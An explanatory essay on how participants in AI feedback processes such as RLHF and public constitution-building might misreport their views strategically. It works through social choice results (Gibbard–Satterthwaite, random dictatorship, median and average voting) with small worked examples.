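# Strategic misreporting by people whose answers shape an AI's rules of conduct

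## How people's answers become rules for an AI, and when an answer is strategic

Strategic misreporting is stating something other than one's actual view in order to pull a collective decision towards that view. In an election, for example, a voter might abandon a favourite who cannot win and vote for a tolerable candidate who can. People can do the same when a company asks them how its AI system should behave. Developers collect ratings, rankings and votes from paid raters or members of the public, and use them to build a model or document that represents those people's views when the developer decides the AI's conduct. Such a model or document can be called a norm proxy. A participant who knows or guesses how the developer builds the proxy can sometimes get more of what they want by answering insincerely.

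Public input is still only one influence on these decisions. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, came from the company and its reviewers, not from a public vote. OpenAI keeps a comparable document, the Model Spec, and writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in ways for the public to give feedback on it. But researchers and companies have tried or proposed several ways to let people's answers shape the rules more directly.

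### Four routes from an answer to a norm

One proposal is to build a separate model of each person and let the models vote. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) applies this to a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The data came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose between pairs of such accidents, and included 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. An algorithm uses each person's comparisons to estimate how much that person cares about features such as the number, age and species of the victims. The estimate predicts which of any two accidents the person would prefer, including accidents the person never saw. The system then merges the individual models into one summary model. When the car meets a dilemma, the summary model gives the rankings the voters would probably choose for the available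 options, and a voting rule picks the winner. The researchers meant the vote only for cases in which every technical way out has failed and the law gives no answer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, pools everyone's comparisons instead. Raters see two outputs and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each output a score r, to these picks by assuming that a rater prefers A to B with probability e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). Further training then pushes the assistant towards outputs with high scores. Fitting one set of scores to raters who disagree combines their views, even though nobody explicitly chooses a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews work showing that the standard formula behaves much like the Borda count, a voting rule that awards each option points for its place in each person's ranking.

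A third route produces a written set of rules. Most directly, people vote on the rules themselves. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,002 American adults used Polis, a website where participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 passed moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept the statements that won agreement across both opinion groups (clusters of participants who had voted alike) until they had 95 distinct ideas. They merged duplicates and reworded the rest as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained a language model on the resulting constitution.

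OpenAI has tried a variant of this third route, basing changes to its written rules, the Model Spec, on people's rankings of sample replies instead of votes on statements. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four replies to each of a series of prompts and explained their choices. Researchers and a reasoning model looked for places where the rankings departed from the Model Spec and drafted amendments. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Several steps separate a participant's answer from the final rule, and at each one someone could reduce the effect of a slanted answer or misread a sincere one.

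In the fourth route, a stand-in takes part on each person's behalf. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, studied groups of three to five people who each write an opinion on a political question. A mediating AI drafts a consensus statement, the members criticise it, and the mediator revises it. The team trained language models to write the opinions and criticisms in place of particular members. A more recent thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), builds "digital twins" of citizens that could express their preferences on each policy separately, instead of choosing between bundles of policies as voters do in an election.

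Jarrett and colleagues judge a representative by whether the process produces outcomes worth as much, on average, to everyone concerned when the representative takes the person's place. The comparison is with how the person behaves in the process, so if someone slants their opinions to sway the mediator, a representative that slants them in the same way passes the test perfectly. Delegating to a model therefore does not remove the strategy and may automate it.

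### A running example and some definitions

Askell and colleagues list lecturing or moralizing to people who have not asked for ethical guidance among the faults that make an assistant annoying and less useful. Suppose a developer asks five people how readily an assistant should volunteer moral criticism, on a scale from 0 (never) to 10 (at every opportunity). Ana wants 2, Ben 3, Carla 5, Dina 6 and Emil 8, and each dislikes a setting more the further it is from their own number.

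A *sincere report* states the participant's actual view, as when Dina writes 6. A *strategic misreport* departs from that view to move the outcome towards it, as when Dina writes 10 because she expects the result to be below 6. The *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns all the reports into one outcome. If the developer takes the average, the five sincere reports give 4.8.

All five people have *single-peaked preferences*. Each has one best point on the scale, the peak, and likes outcomes less the further they are from it on either side. Dina, for example, prefers 5 to 4 and 7 to 8. Many real opinions do not fit this pattern. Someone might be equally content with an assistant that keeps its moral views private and one that states them openly, but strongly dislike one that only hints at them.

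A *dominant strategy* is a report that serves a participant at least as well as any other report, whatever the rest of the group does. Under averaging, writing 10 is a dominant strategy for a person whose peak is 10. Dina has no dominant strategy, because her best report depends on what the others write. The other four reports add up to 18, so her best reply is 10. If all four had written 7, her best reply would have been 2, which brings the average to exactly 6.

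A rule is *strategyproof* when sincere reporting is a dominant strategy for every participant. One such rule draws one of the five people by lot and adopts that person's number. Dina can't gain by misreporting, because her number matters only if she is drawn, and then the assistant follows it. The drawback is that one time in five the assistant follows Emil's 8, whatever the other four think. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s established that strategyproof rules without some drawback of this kind are scarce once there are three or more options.

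Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the definition to raters. A training method is strategyproof if each rater does at least as well, on average, by labelling according to their true preferences as by labelling any other way, whatever data the other raters supply. They judge how well a rater does by how the finished assistant behaves, not by the reward model's scores, because raters care about what the assistant will do.

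### Exaggerating, misordering and coordinating

Exaggeration is the simplest misreport. When Dina writes 10 instead of 6, the average rises from 4.8 to 5.6, so the outcome is 0.4 points from her true answer instead of 1.2. Emil also gains, while Ana, Ben and Carla lose.

A rater who only picks between two outputs, without giving a number, can still exaggerate a preference. Under the RLHF formula, the more reliably a rater picks one output over another, the stronger the inferred preference. If Ana's score for a reticent reply exceeds her score for a critical one by 1, she will sincerely pick the reticent reply about 73% of the time. If she instead picks it about 95% of the time, she will look like someone whose scores differ by 3. Kleine Buening and colleagues model a strategic rater this way, as someone who labels throughout as though they held a different set of preferences.

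Misordering needs a ballot on which people rank options. Let the developer show the five participants four sample replies, pitched at 1, 4, 7 and 10 on the scale, and score the rankings by the Borda count, with 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and none for a last. (OpenAI's participants ranked four replies too, though the company did not simply add up points.) Sincere rankings follow from the distances:

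| Participant | Peak | Sincere ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1, 4, 7, 10 |
| Ben | 3 | 4, 1, 7, 10 |
| Carla | 5 | 4, 7, 1, 10 |
| Dina | 6 | 7, 4, 10, 1 |
| Emil | 8 | 7, 10, 4, 1 |

The reply at 4 wins with 11 points, against 10 for the reply at 7. Dina prefers 7 and already ranks it first, so she cannot raise it, but she can lower its rival. If she submits the order 7, 10, 1, 4, the reply at 4 drops to 9 points and 7 wins with its 10. She reports her favourite truthfully but lies about the lower places, where she claims to like two replies better than one she finds quite acceptable.

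The manoeuvre is somewhat risky for Dina. Carla can respond in kind by moving 7 to the bottom of her own list and submitting 4, 1, 10, 7. The reply at 4 then wins again with 9 points, and the reply at 1, which Dina likes least, finishes one point behind.

Coordination matters most where one person cannot improve the outcome alone. Suppose the developer, now wary of extreme answers, discards the highest and lowest reports and averages the other three. Sincere reports give (3 + 5 + 6) / 3, or about 4.7. Emil gains nothing by writing 10, because the developer would discard his report anyway. But if he and Dina agree to both write 10, the developer discards only one of the two tens, along with Ana's 2, and the outcome is (3 + 5 + 10) / 3 = 6. That is exactly Dina's peak, and better than the 5.3 she could have reached by exaggerating alone. Participants who coordinate their reports in this way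 form a *bloc*.

### Honest error and outside attack

An answer can be wrong without being strategic. Ben might take "moral criticism" to include warnings about physical danger, and write 9 in good faith. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that much rating data has similar problems: people answer without holding an opinion, make one up from cues in the question, or read the same question differently. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Errors that large could well distort a norm proxy more than a handful of strategists would. They also need a different remedy, because a strategyproof rule removes Dina's reason to write 10 but doesn't correct Ben's misreading, which requires a clearer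 question.

Outsiders who tamper with the data pose a different problem. Someone who breaks into the database and flips labels, or floods a consultation with fake accounts, has no right to a say, so the developer can try to detect the corrupted entries and remove them. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their work from research on such tampering, which typically assumes that an adversary has manipulated some fraction of the samples. The developer cannot just remove Dina's report, because she belongs to the group whose views the assistant should reflect, and discarding her report would discard her view along with the exaggeration. The same applies to a bloc of supporters whom a campaign has urged to take part, provided they are real participants pushing for what they believe.

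### Why it matters that a model learns from the answer

An ordinary vote counts towards one decision, but an answer that trains a model also influences cases nobody has yet thought of. In the Moral Machine approach, about 14 comparisons per person feed a system meant to rank any set of accidents a car might face. RLHF generalises from people's answers in the same way on smaller matters, such as when an assistant should offer moral criticism. A rater may see that the critical reply is better in one conversation but still choose the uncritical one, because they expect the reward model to apply their choice to thousands of conversations where criticism would be out of place. The rater has then misreported which reply is better, though this may be a rational way to steer the assistant.

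*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) models this contrast formally. A naive user responds to each item to maximize immediate satisfaction. A strategic user chooses a way of responding that maximizes total satisfaction over all T rounds, taking into account what the algorithm will learn. The two behave identically when T = 1, because there are no later rounds to consider.

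The researchers tested the idea on 750 people with a music player they had built. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and the other half heard only that the researchers wanted to learn about people's tastes. The two groups behaved differently on almost every measure. Participants who heard that the algorithm relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who heard that it relied mainly on listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half described doing something similar on the platforms they normally use, and some said they ignore things they enjoy to avoid getting too much of the same.

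Those listeners were tuning their own recommendations, and nobody was trying to move them in another direction. An assistant's norms apply to many people at once, so participants have more reason to compete over them, but each has less influence. In a simple average of 1,002 reports, Dina's four points of exaggeration would move the outcome by 0.004.

The incentive also affects only people who know or suspect what their answers are for. Moral Machine began as a study of how people judge such dilemmas, and the idea of using the data to automate decisions came later, so its visitors had little reason to answer strategically to influence future cars. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI, by contrast, received an invitation that read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).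 Such knowledge can change behaviour. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found that people played a bargaining game differently when they believed their choices would train an AI, although the researchers did not ask the players why, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

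## The impossibility theorems and what they assume

Dina could gain by lying under both the average and the Borda count, so a developer might look for a rule that gives her no reason to lie. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, traces doubts about such a rule to 1961, when Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson thought it unlikely that any voting procedure could stop voters from gaining by voting insincerely. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that none can, apart from some trivial exceptions, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975.

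Even a very small election can show the difficulty. Finn, Gita and Hana choose among four draft rules for an assistant, A, B, C and D, by the Borda count, with 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first to fourth place. Finn and Gita rank them A, B, C, D. Hana ranks them B, A, C, D.

| Hana's ballot | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere: B, A, C, D | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | A |
| Insincere: B, C, D, A | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 | B |

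Hana's lie works as Dina's did, by taking points from the rival.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

If a rule picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, lets participants submit any ranking, and allows at least three options to win, then either the same participant always gets their favourite among those options, or someone can sometimes do better by misreporting. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states the same result in another form, that a rule that doesn't use chance is manipulable, dictatorial or limited to at most two possible outcomes.

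The exception for two outcomes is useful because in a majority vote between two options, the only possible lie is to vote for the option you like less, which can't help you. But the exception depends on how many outcomes can actually occur, not how many options are on the ballot. If a developer vetoes D in advance, three drafts could still win, so the theorem still applies.

"Dictatorial" also has a narrow meaning here. A dictator is one particular person whose ballot always decides the result, however everyone else votes. Merely agreeing with the result does not make Carla a dictator.

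### Why the theorem holds

Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, gives a proof that starts with two people and then adds more. Suppose Gita and Hana rank at least three options, and their rule is strategyproof and adopts any option they both rank first. (Strategyproofness alone guarantees the second property for any option that can win.) The proof relies mainly on two facts about such a rule.

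Under a rule where nobody can gain by lying, if Gita moves a losing option Y to a new place in her ranking and nothing else changes, the winner either stays the same or becomes Y. Suppose instead that the winner changed from X to a third option, Z. Gita ranks X and Z in the same order before and after the move. If she prefers Z, she could have gained before the move by submitting the new ranking as a lie. If she prefers X, she could gain after it by submitting the old one.

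*Persistence.* If X wins, it keeps winning as long as no option moves from below it to above it in anyone's ranking. Suppose Gita changed her ranking within this limit and Y won instead. If she originally ranked Y above X, the change would have been a profitable lie. If she originally ranked X above Y, she still does, so reporting her old ranking would now be a profitable lie.

It follows that an option cannot win if both people rank the same other option above it. Suppose Z won although both prefer Y. Now suppose both move Y to the top of their rankings. Y was already above Z, so no option has moved from below Z to above it, and Z must still win. But both now put Y first, so Y must win, which is a contradiction.

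The next step is to show that the winner is always Gita's favourite or Hana's. Suppose Gita's favourite is X, Hana's is Y, and Z wins. Gita now moves Y up to second place. The winner must be Z or Y, and it is Y because both voters now rank Y above Z. Hana then moves X up to second place, and Y still wins. If they make the same changes in the opposite order, Hana's move makes X win, and X still wins after Gita's. The final ballots are the same in both orders, but no rule can pick different winners from identical ballots, so Z cannot have won.

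It remains to show that the same person's favourite always wins. Suppose X wins on some pair of ballots where Gita favours X and Hana favours Y. Then X wins on every pair with those favourites. If Y won on another such pair, Gita could move Y to second place and Hana could move X to second place on both pairs, and by persistence X and Y would again both have to win on the same ballots.

The next step is to change one favourite at a time. If Gita moves Z to the top, the winner must be X or Z, because only Z has moved. It must also be one of the two favourites, now Z and Y, so Z wins. If Hana instead switches her favourite from Y to Z, X still wins. If Z won instead, the same argument applied to Hana would make Y win when she switched back, but X is known to win there. Gita's favourite therefore still wins after each change.

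These single changes lead from any pair of differing favourites to any other, but only if there is a third option. To get from Gita favouring X and Hana favouring Y to the reverse, Hana switches to Z, then Gita to Y, then Hana to X. With only two options, the first switch would make them agree, and the outcome doesn't show who is in charge when both want the same thing. The theorem therefore fails with two options, where the rule "adopt X unless both prefer Y" is strategyproof and neither person is a dictator.

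For larger groups, requiring Gita and Hana to submit the same ranking turns a rule for n people into a rule for n − 1, which has a dictator if the theorem holds for smaller groups. If the dictator is someone else, that person also dictates when Gita and Hana differ. If the dictator is the pair, the two-person result makes one of them a dictator whenever the others' ballots are held fixed. A change in another participant's ballot, say Ida's, cannot transfer power from Gita to Hana, because it would give Ida a reason to misreport. The change would have to reverse at least one pair in her ranking, for example from X above Y to Y above X. When Gita favours Y and Hana favours X, Ida could then submit the changed ballot insincerely and get X, which she prefers, instead of Y.

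Gibbard's original proof instead used a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking meets five reasonable-seeming conditions. Gibbard, as Vlek outlines, built a collective ranking from a strategyproof rule, placing X above Y if X would win once everyone had moved those two options to the top of their rankings. This meets all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators, so Arrow's theorem implies that there is a dictator.

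### Ratings and free text

Rankings leave out how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Ratings would let Hana tell the developer that she likes B only slightly better than A, but they would also let her overstate the difference. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, prove that voting rules that depend on the strength of preferences cannot be strategyproof.

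Gibbard's more general 1973 result covers any procedure in which each participant i chooses a message sᵢ from some set, and the messages together determine an outcome g(s₁, …, sₙ). The messages can be rankings, scores, speeches or anything else, and none is defined as honest. Gibbard asked when every participant, whatever their preferences, has a message that is a dominant strategy. If at least three outcomes are possible, this happens only when one participant can force any of those outcomes alone.

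Suppose a developer replaces ballots with essays. Participants write what they think about moral criticism, and a language model that always gives the same output for the same input reads the essays and selects one of several draft rules. Suppose also that each person always had a best essay to send, whatever the others wrote. The developer could then hire a clerk to ask people for their rankings and send the model the best essay for each ranking. Nobody could gain by lying to the clerk, because the clerk would already send the best essay for their true preferences. The clerk and the model together would therefore form a strategyproof voting rule, which must have either a dictator or at most two possible outcomes.

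This argument holds even if the model understands every essay perfectly, because the difficulty comes from combining conflicting wishes into one outcome. But the theorem does not show that the best essay contains a falsehood. If Hana has two sincere concerns about draft A, her best essay may dwell on the one that Finn and Gita are more likely to share. Strategy in free text can consist entirely of emphasis, so it is harder to say what a sincere report would have been than it is with a ranking, where a departure from someone's true view is clear.

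### Rules that use chance

Letting one participant, drawn by lot, decide is strategyproof and creates no permanent dictator, so chance offers a way around the 1973 theorem. Gibbard's 1977 paper established how far chance can help by studying rules under which the submitted rankings determine each option's probability of winning.

Whether a lie benefits someone under such a rule depends on how they compare lotteries, which their ranking alone does not determine. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give the example of someone who prefers a to b and b to c. If the options are worth 3, 2 and 0 to this person, a guaranteed b is better than an even chance of a or c, which is worth 1.5 on average. If they are worth 3, 1 and 0, the gamble is better than b. Gibbard therefore requires that no lie raise a participant's expected value, for any values that fit their true ranking.

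He proved that every rule meeting this standard amounts to a lottery over two kinds of simpler rule, with chances fixed before anyone votes. *Unilateral* rules depend on only one participant's ballot, and *duple* rules can produce only two outcomes. Here are three such lotteries, applied to the sincere ballots of Finn, Gita and Hana:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a ballot and adopt its first choice | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
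| Draw two options and hold a majority vote between them | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Give each option one lottery ticket per Borda point and draw a ticket | 8/18 | 7/18 | 3/18 | 0 |

Gibbard uses the first two as examples. The third is a version of a scheme by Richard Zeckhauser, which Gibbard mentions in a footnote. Under the ordinary Borda count, Hana won the election by falsely submitting B, C, D, A. If she submits the same ranking here, B still has 7 tickets, but A loses one to C and one to D. She likes both of them less than A, so the lie only hurts her.

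But draft C has a one-in-six chance under the last two rules, although all three participants prefer both A and B to it. If the developer insists that an option must have no chance when everyone ranks some other option above it, the lottery can't include duple rules. Everyone might prefer a third option to both of the outcomes a duple rule allows, and the rule would still select one of those two.

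A unilateral rule remains possible only if it always adopts the first choice of the person whose ballot it uses. Suppose the rule that uses Hana's ballot sometimes selected A, her second choice, over B, her first. Because it ignores Finn's and Gita's ballots, it would do so even if they also preferred B, and A would then have a chance of being chosen when it should have none. With three or more options, the only possible rules left are lotteries over dictators. If the developer treats everyone alike, each participant has the same chance of being the dictator, and the rule is *random dictatorship*. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein.

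Random dictatorship is poor at finding compromises. Suppose two people each value their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a third option at 0.9. The draw gives each of them 0.5 on average, while the third option would give both 0.9. Gibbard proved that, with three or more options, the only strategyproof rules that avoid leaving everyone worse off in this way are outright dictatorships.

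He considered all these mixtures "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide. Conitzer and Walsh think some of them are perhaps not entirely unreasonable. For an AI's norms, much depends on how often the developer draws. A single draw could impose Emil's 8 on everybody for the life of the model. If the developer drew again for every conversation, each of the five would set the norm about a fifth of the time, but the assistant would moralise in one conversation and hold back in the next for no reason a user could see.

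Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that reads essays also turns messages into probabilities. Gibbard's *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978) extends his result from rankings to any finite sets of messages and outcomes. A length limit makes the number of possible essays finite. If everyone always had a best essay, the procedure would have to treat those essays as a mixture of unilateral and duple rules would. A mediator that weighs people's concerns against one another doesn't treat essays that way, so it can't guarantee that everyone always has a best essay.

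### How common, easy and harmful the lies are

A rule counts as manipulable if there is even one possible set of ballots on which one person gains by lying. There may be many other sets on which nobody can. If four people instead of two had ranked A, B, C, D, Hana's lie would have cut A's score from 14 to 12, and A would still have beaten B, which had 11.

Later work limits how rare such opportunities can be. Conitzer and Walsh report a theorem by Mossel and Rácz about rules with three or more options that differ substantially from every strategyproof rule. If all rankings are equally likely, the probability that someone can gain by lying under such a rule may shrink as participants are added, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of their number. Real opinions are not random rankings, as Conitzer and Walsh also point out, so we can infer little from this bound about any particular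 consultation. In a large group, each person may still have very little to gain by lying.

The difficulty of finding a profitable lie may deter some misreporting, but it varies with the voting rule and the number of people lying together. Under a Borda count, one person who knows the other ballots can easily find a profitable lie if one exists. They put the option they want to win first, then fill each lower place with any option that can go there without overtaking it. For two people lying together, the problem is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. It is NP-hard for even one person under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots.

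The difficulty of computing a successful lie protects an AI consultation very little. Four sample replies have only 24 possible rankings, and a computer can try them all. In experiments with the single transferable vote, Walsh often found a successful lie quickly even with hundreds of options, because the hardest cases seldom came up.

Theorists disagree about whether these lies do harm. Voters who abandon a hopeless third candidate may produce the same result as a runoff, and Conitzer and Walsh note that some theorists think manipulation is no concern for democracy. Conitzer and Walsh themselves are concerned, because a popular option can lose when everyone expects it to, and afterwards nobody can tell how popular it was. In addition, people who know less about the rule or the other voters cast less effective votes, and everyone wastes effort on tactics.

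The loss of information seems especially serious when a model learns from the ballots, because Hana's false ranking also counts as evidence that she prefers D to A. Lies can also leave everyone worse off. If Finn and Gita foresee Hana's lie and both respond by submitting A, C, D, B, A and C tie with 6 points each, although all three really rank C third.

### When people cannot hold every preference

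The proof depended on people being able to rank the options in any order, so that Gita could place Y directly below X, whatever X and Y were. On the scale from 0 to 10, single-peaked preferences often rule this out. Someone with such preferences and a peak at 2 would not rank 8 second. If all participants have single-peaked preferences, the theorem does not apply, and a developer can use the median report, which is strategyproof and has no dictator. But Conitzer and Walsh warn that a developer cannot make people's preferences single-peaked, and that rejecting every ballot that doesn't fit the pattern merely forces some participants to misreport.

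Splitting a decision into yes-or-no majority votes is another way to remove the incentive to lie, but it works only if people's views on each rule do not depend on whether the others pass. Although a majority vote between two outcomes is strategyproof, two yes-or-no questions allow four possible documents. Suppose Hana wants the assistant to answer detailed medical questions only if it also adds warnings. Her best vote on the first rule depends on whether she expects the second to pass.

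### What participants know, and what a developer can hide

Hana knew exactly how Finn and Gita would vote, but people who answer a developer's survey usually know neither the other answers nor the formula. One might therefore object that the theorems describe an opportunity to manipulate that nobody can recognise. Vlek lists ignorance among the reasons people may fail to manipulate a rule that permits it.

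Hana would have reason to lie even if she knew much less. Suppose she knows only that Finn and Gita each have A and B in their top two places, but not in which order. If she submits B, C, D, A, then B gets at least 7 points, A at most 6 and C at most 4, so B is certain to win. If she votes sincerely, A wins whenever both of the others put it first. Lying can therefore help her and cannot hurt her, and she only needs to know which two drafts are the serious contenders.

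Keeping the rule secret makes her task harder, but it does not make honesty her best strategy. Suppose she thinks the developer is equally likely to use the Borda count or to adopt the draft with the most first places. If she is sincere, A wins under both rules. If she submits the ranking B, C, D, A, the Borda count selects B and the other rule still selects A. Misreporting therefore raises her chance of getting B from zero to one half, and otherwise A wins as before. To participants with such beliefs, a secret choice between rules is a lottery over rules, which Gibbard's 1977 theorem covers.

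The best case for secrecy comes from rules that produce a shortlist instead of one winner. Conitzer and Walsh describe several that are strategyproof under certain assumptions about how people compare shortlists. This guarantee holds only while participants have no settled idea of how the developer will choose from the list. If they learn that it takes the first entry alphabetically, or draws one at random, the impossibility results apply again. Insiders and well-connected groups would probably find out first, which would give them an advantage over participants who answered without knowing. Those participants also could not check whether the developer had followed the rule.

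## Why averages reward exaggeration and medians do not

Single-peaked preferences make a strategyproof rule possible, but averaging is not strategyproof. Dina gained by exaggerating while the other four answered sincerely, but they had no reason to be sincere.

### When everyone exaggerates at once

Suppose the developer then asks the same five people how many warnings the assistant should add to medical answers, from 0 (none) to 10 (as many as possible). This time the peaks are 2 for Ana, 4 for Ben, 5 for Carla, 6 for Dina and 9 for Emil. If all five report sincerely, the average is 5.2.

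Dina needs the five reports to add up to 30 to bring the average to her peak. The others add up to 20, so she should write 10. Carla needs a total of 25 and the others give her 21, so she should write 4. Ana and Ben would have to write negative numbers, so 0 is the best they can do. Emil would have to write 28, so he settles for 10. If all five reason this way at once, the average is 4.8. That is slightly too low for Carla, so she raises her report to 5. Now nobody can do better by changing only their own report, which makes this a *Nash equilibrium*.

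| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dina | Emil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere report | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 5.2 |
| Equilibrium report | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Renault and Trannoy (2005), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, studied averaging votes among people with single-peaked preferences. In every equilibrium, anyone whose peak, or favorite outcome, lies above the actual outcome reports the maximum, because otherwise they could raise their report a little and pull the outcome closer. Likewise, anyone whose peak lies below the outcome reports the minimum. Only someone whose peak equals the outcome can report anything in between, so if all the peaks differ, at most one person does.

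Carla's report matches her true view only by coincidence. Rollmann, in *Voting over Resource Allocation*, imagines three members of a volleyball team who want to spend 25, 40 and 65 of their 100 euros on balls. In equilibrium they ask for 0, 20 and 100. The average is 40, so the middle member gets the amount she wants by asking for 20.

There is only one equilibrium outcome. Suppose there were two, say 5 and 6. People with peaks above 6 would report 10 in both cases, and people with peaks below 5 would report 0 in both. People with peaks between 5 and 6 would report 10 when the outcome was 5 and 0 when it was 6. Someone with a peak at exactly 5 or 6 could not report a higher number at 6 than at 5 either. Since nobody's report would be higher when the outcome was 6, the average could not rise from 5 to 6.

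A bloc cannot improve on the equilibrium either. If its members all want a higher outcome, their peaks lie above the current one, so they are already reporting the maximum. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, give this result and add that large groups reach the same outcome whether or not people know one another's preferences. That outcome is the point where the share of people who want more equals the point's position on the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, for instance, the outcome is 6 if 60% of people have peaks above 6.

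French firms take part in a similar vote. They pay a training tax and choose which schools and colleges receive it, so the overall split is an average of their choices, weighted by what each firm pays. A firm may divide its payment, but Renault and Trannoy observe that firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one institution. This fits the equilibrium, but convenience would explain it just as well.

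### What the record loses

In the example, strategy moved the outcome by only 0.2. A developer who needed only that number could accept that, but four of the five recorded opinions are false. If the peaks had been 4.8, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2, the equilibrium reports would still have been 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. No formula applied to the reports afterwards can distinguish a group in almost complete agreement from a group with real differences.

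A model trained on these reports would learn that two people in five want no medical warnings at all and another two in five want as many as possible. If the developer then used the model to adapt the assistant to different users, or to predict views on a related question, the results would reflect extreme views that these people do not hold.

Exaggeration can also move the average a long way. Suppose 70 people out of 100 want 7 and the other 30 want 0, which gives a sincere average of 4.9. If the 70 all write 10, the average is exactly 7, and the 30 cannot pull it back down because they are already at the bottom of the scale. Renault and Trannoy calculate that strategic answers in a large group can shift the average by up to about 21% of the scale, so a sincere average of 5 could end up anywhere from about 2.9 to 7.1. Averaging gives extra power to people with moderate views because they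 have more room to exaggerate than people at the ends.

### Why the median removes the incentive

When the developer puts the reports in order, the median is the middle one. The median of the five sincere reports is 5. Dina prefers 6, but if she reports 10 instead, the median is still 5. She can move it only by reporting a number below 5, which takes the outcome further from her peak.

The same reasoning gives a general proof. Take any odd number of participants, fix everyone's report except Dina's, and put the others in order. Call the two middle ones L and R. If Dina's report falls between L and R, it becomes the median. If it is lower than L, the median is L, and if it is higher than R, the median is R. In every case the outcome is the point between L and R nearest to her report. Because her preferences are single-peaked, the point she likes best in that range is the one nearest to her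 peak. Reporting her peak gets her that point, whatever L and R are, so she doesn't need to know what the others wrote.

With the others at 2, 4, 5 and 9, Dina can move the median anywhere between 4 and 5, and the average anywhere between 4 and 6. Averaging therefore gives her more influence, but she has to lie to use it. If she reports her true peak of 6, the average is 5.2, but if she writes 10, it rises to 6.

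With an even number of participants, the median can still reward exaggeration if the developer averages the two middle reports. If two people want 4 and 6, for example, the first can report 2 and get exactly 4. The developer can prevent this by always taking the lower of the two middle reports or by adding one fixed vote.

Lying doesn't always hurt the liar under a strategyproof rule. Dina can write 10 under the median and lose nothing, but the record will be wrong even though the outcome is right. Bad equilibria are also possible. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, point out that if everyone reports the same number, even one nobody wants, no single person can change the result. Such an equilibrium seems unlikely to arise by calculation, because everyone would have to give up a sincere report that could only have helped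 them. Harmless misreports like Dina's are a more realistic worry, and many participants in Puppe and Rollmann's experiment made them.

### Medians with fixed votes

The median can also be harsh on minorities. If three people want 0 and two want 10, and all of them answer honestly, the median is 0 and the average is 4. Divided groups like this are the main reason Renault and Trannoy take averaging seriously even though it rewards exaggeration.

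A developer can also get a compromise from a median by adding some fixed votes before anyone reports and taking the median of all the votes. The proof above still holds, because the fixed votes are equivalent to participants whose reports never change. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) restates a theorem that Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 about rules that depend only on people's peaks, treat everyone alike and never choose an outcome when everyone prefers some other one. If participants can have any single-peaked preferences, the strategyproof rules of this kind are exactly the medians of the n reported peaks and n − 1 fixed votes.

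Five participants therefore call for four fixed votes:

| Fixed votes | Outcome for peaks 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 | Outcome for peaks 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 (the ordinary median) | 5 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 (the lowest peak wins) | 2 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 (the highest peak wins) | 9 | 10 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 4 |

Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) prove in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* that the evenly spaced votes in the last row give the only strategyproof rule that is proportional, meaning that when everybody wants one end of the scale or the other, the outcome matches the share of people who want each end. Renault and Trannoy arrived at the same formula by working out the equilibrium outcome of averaging.

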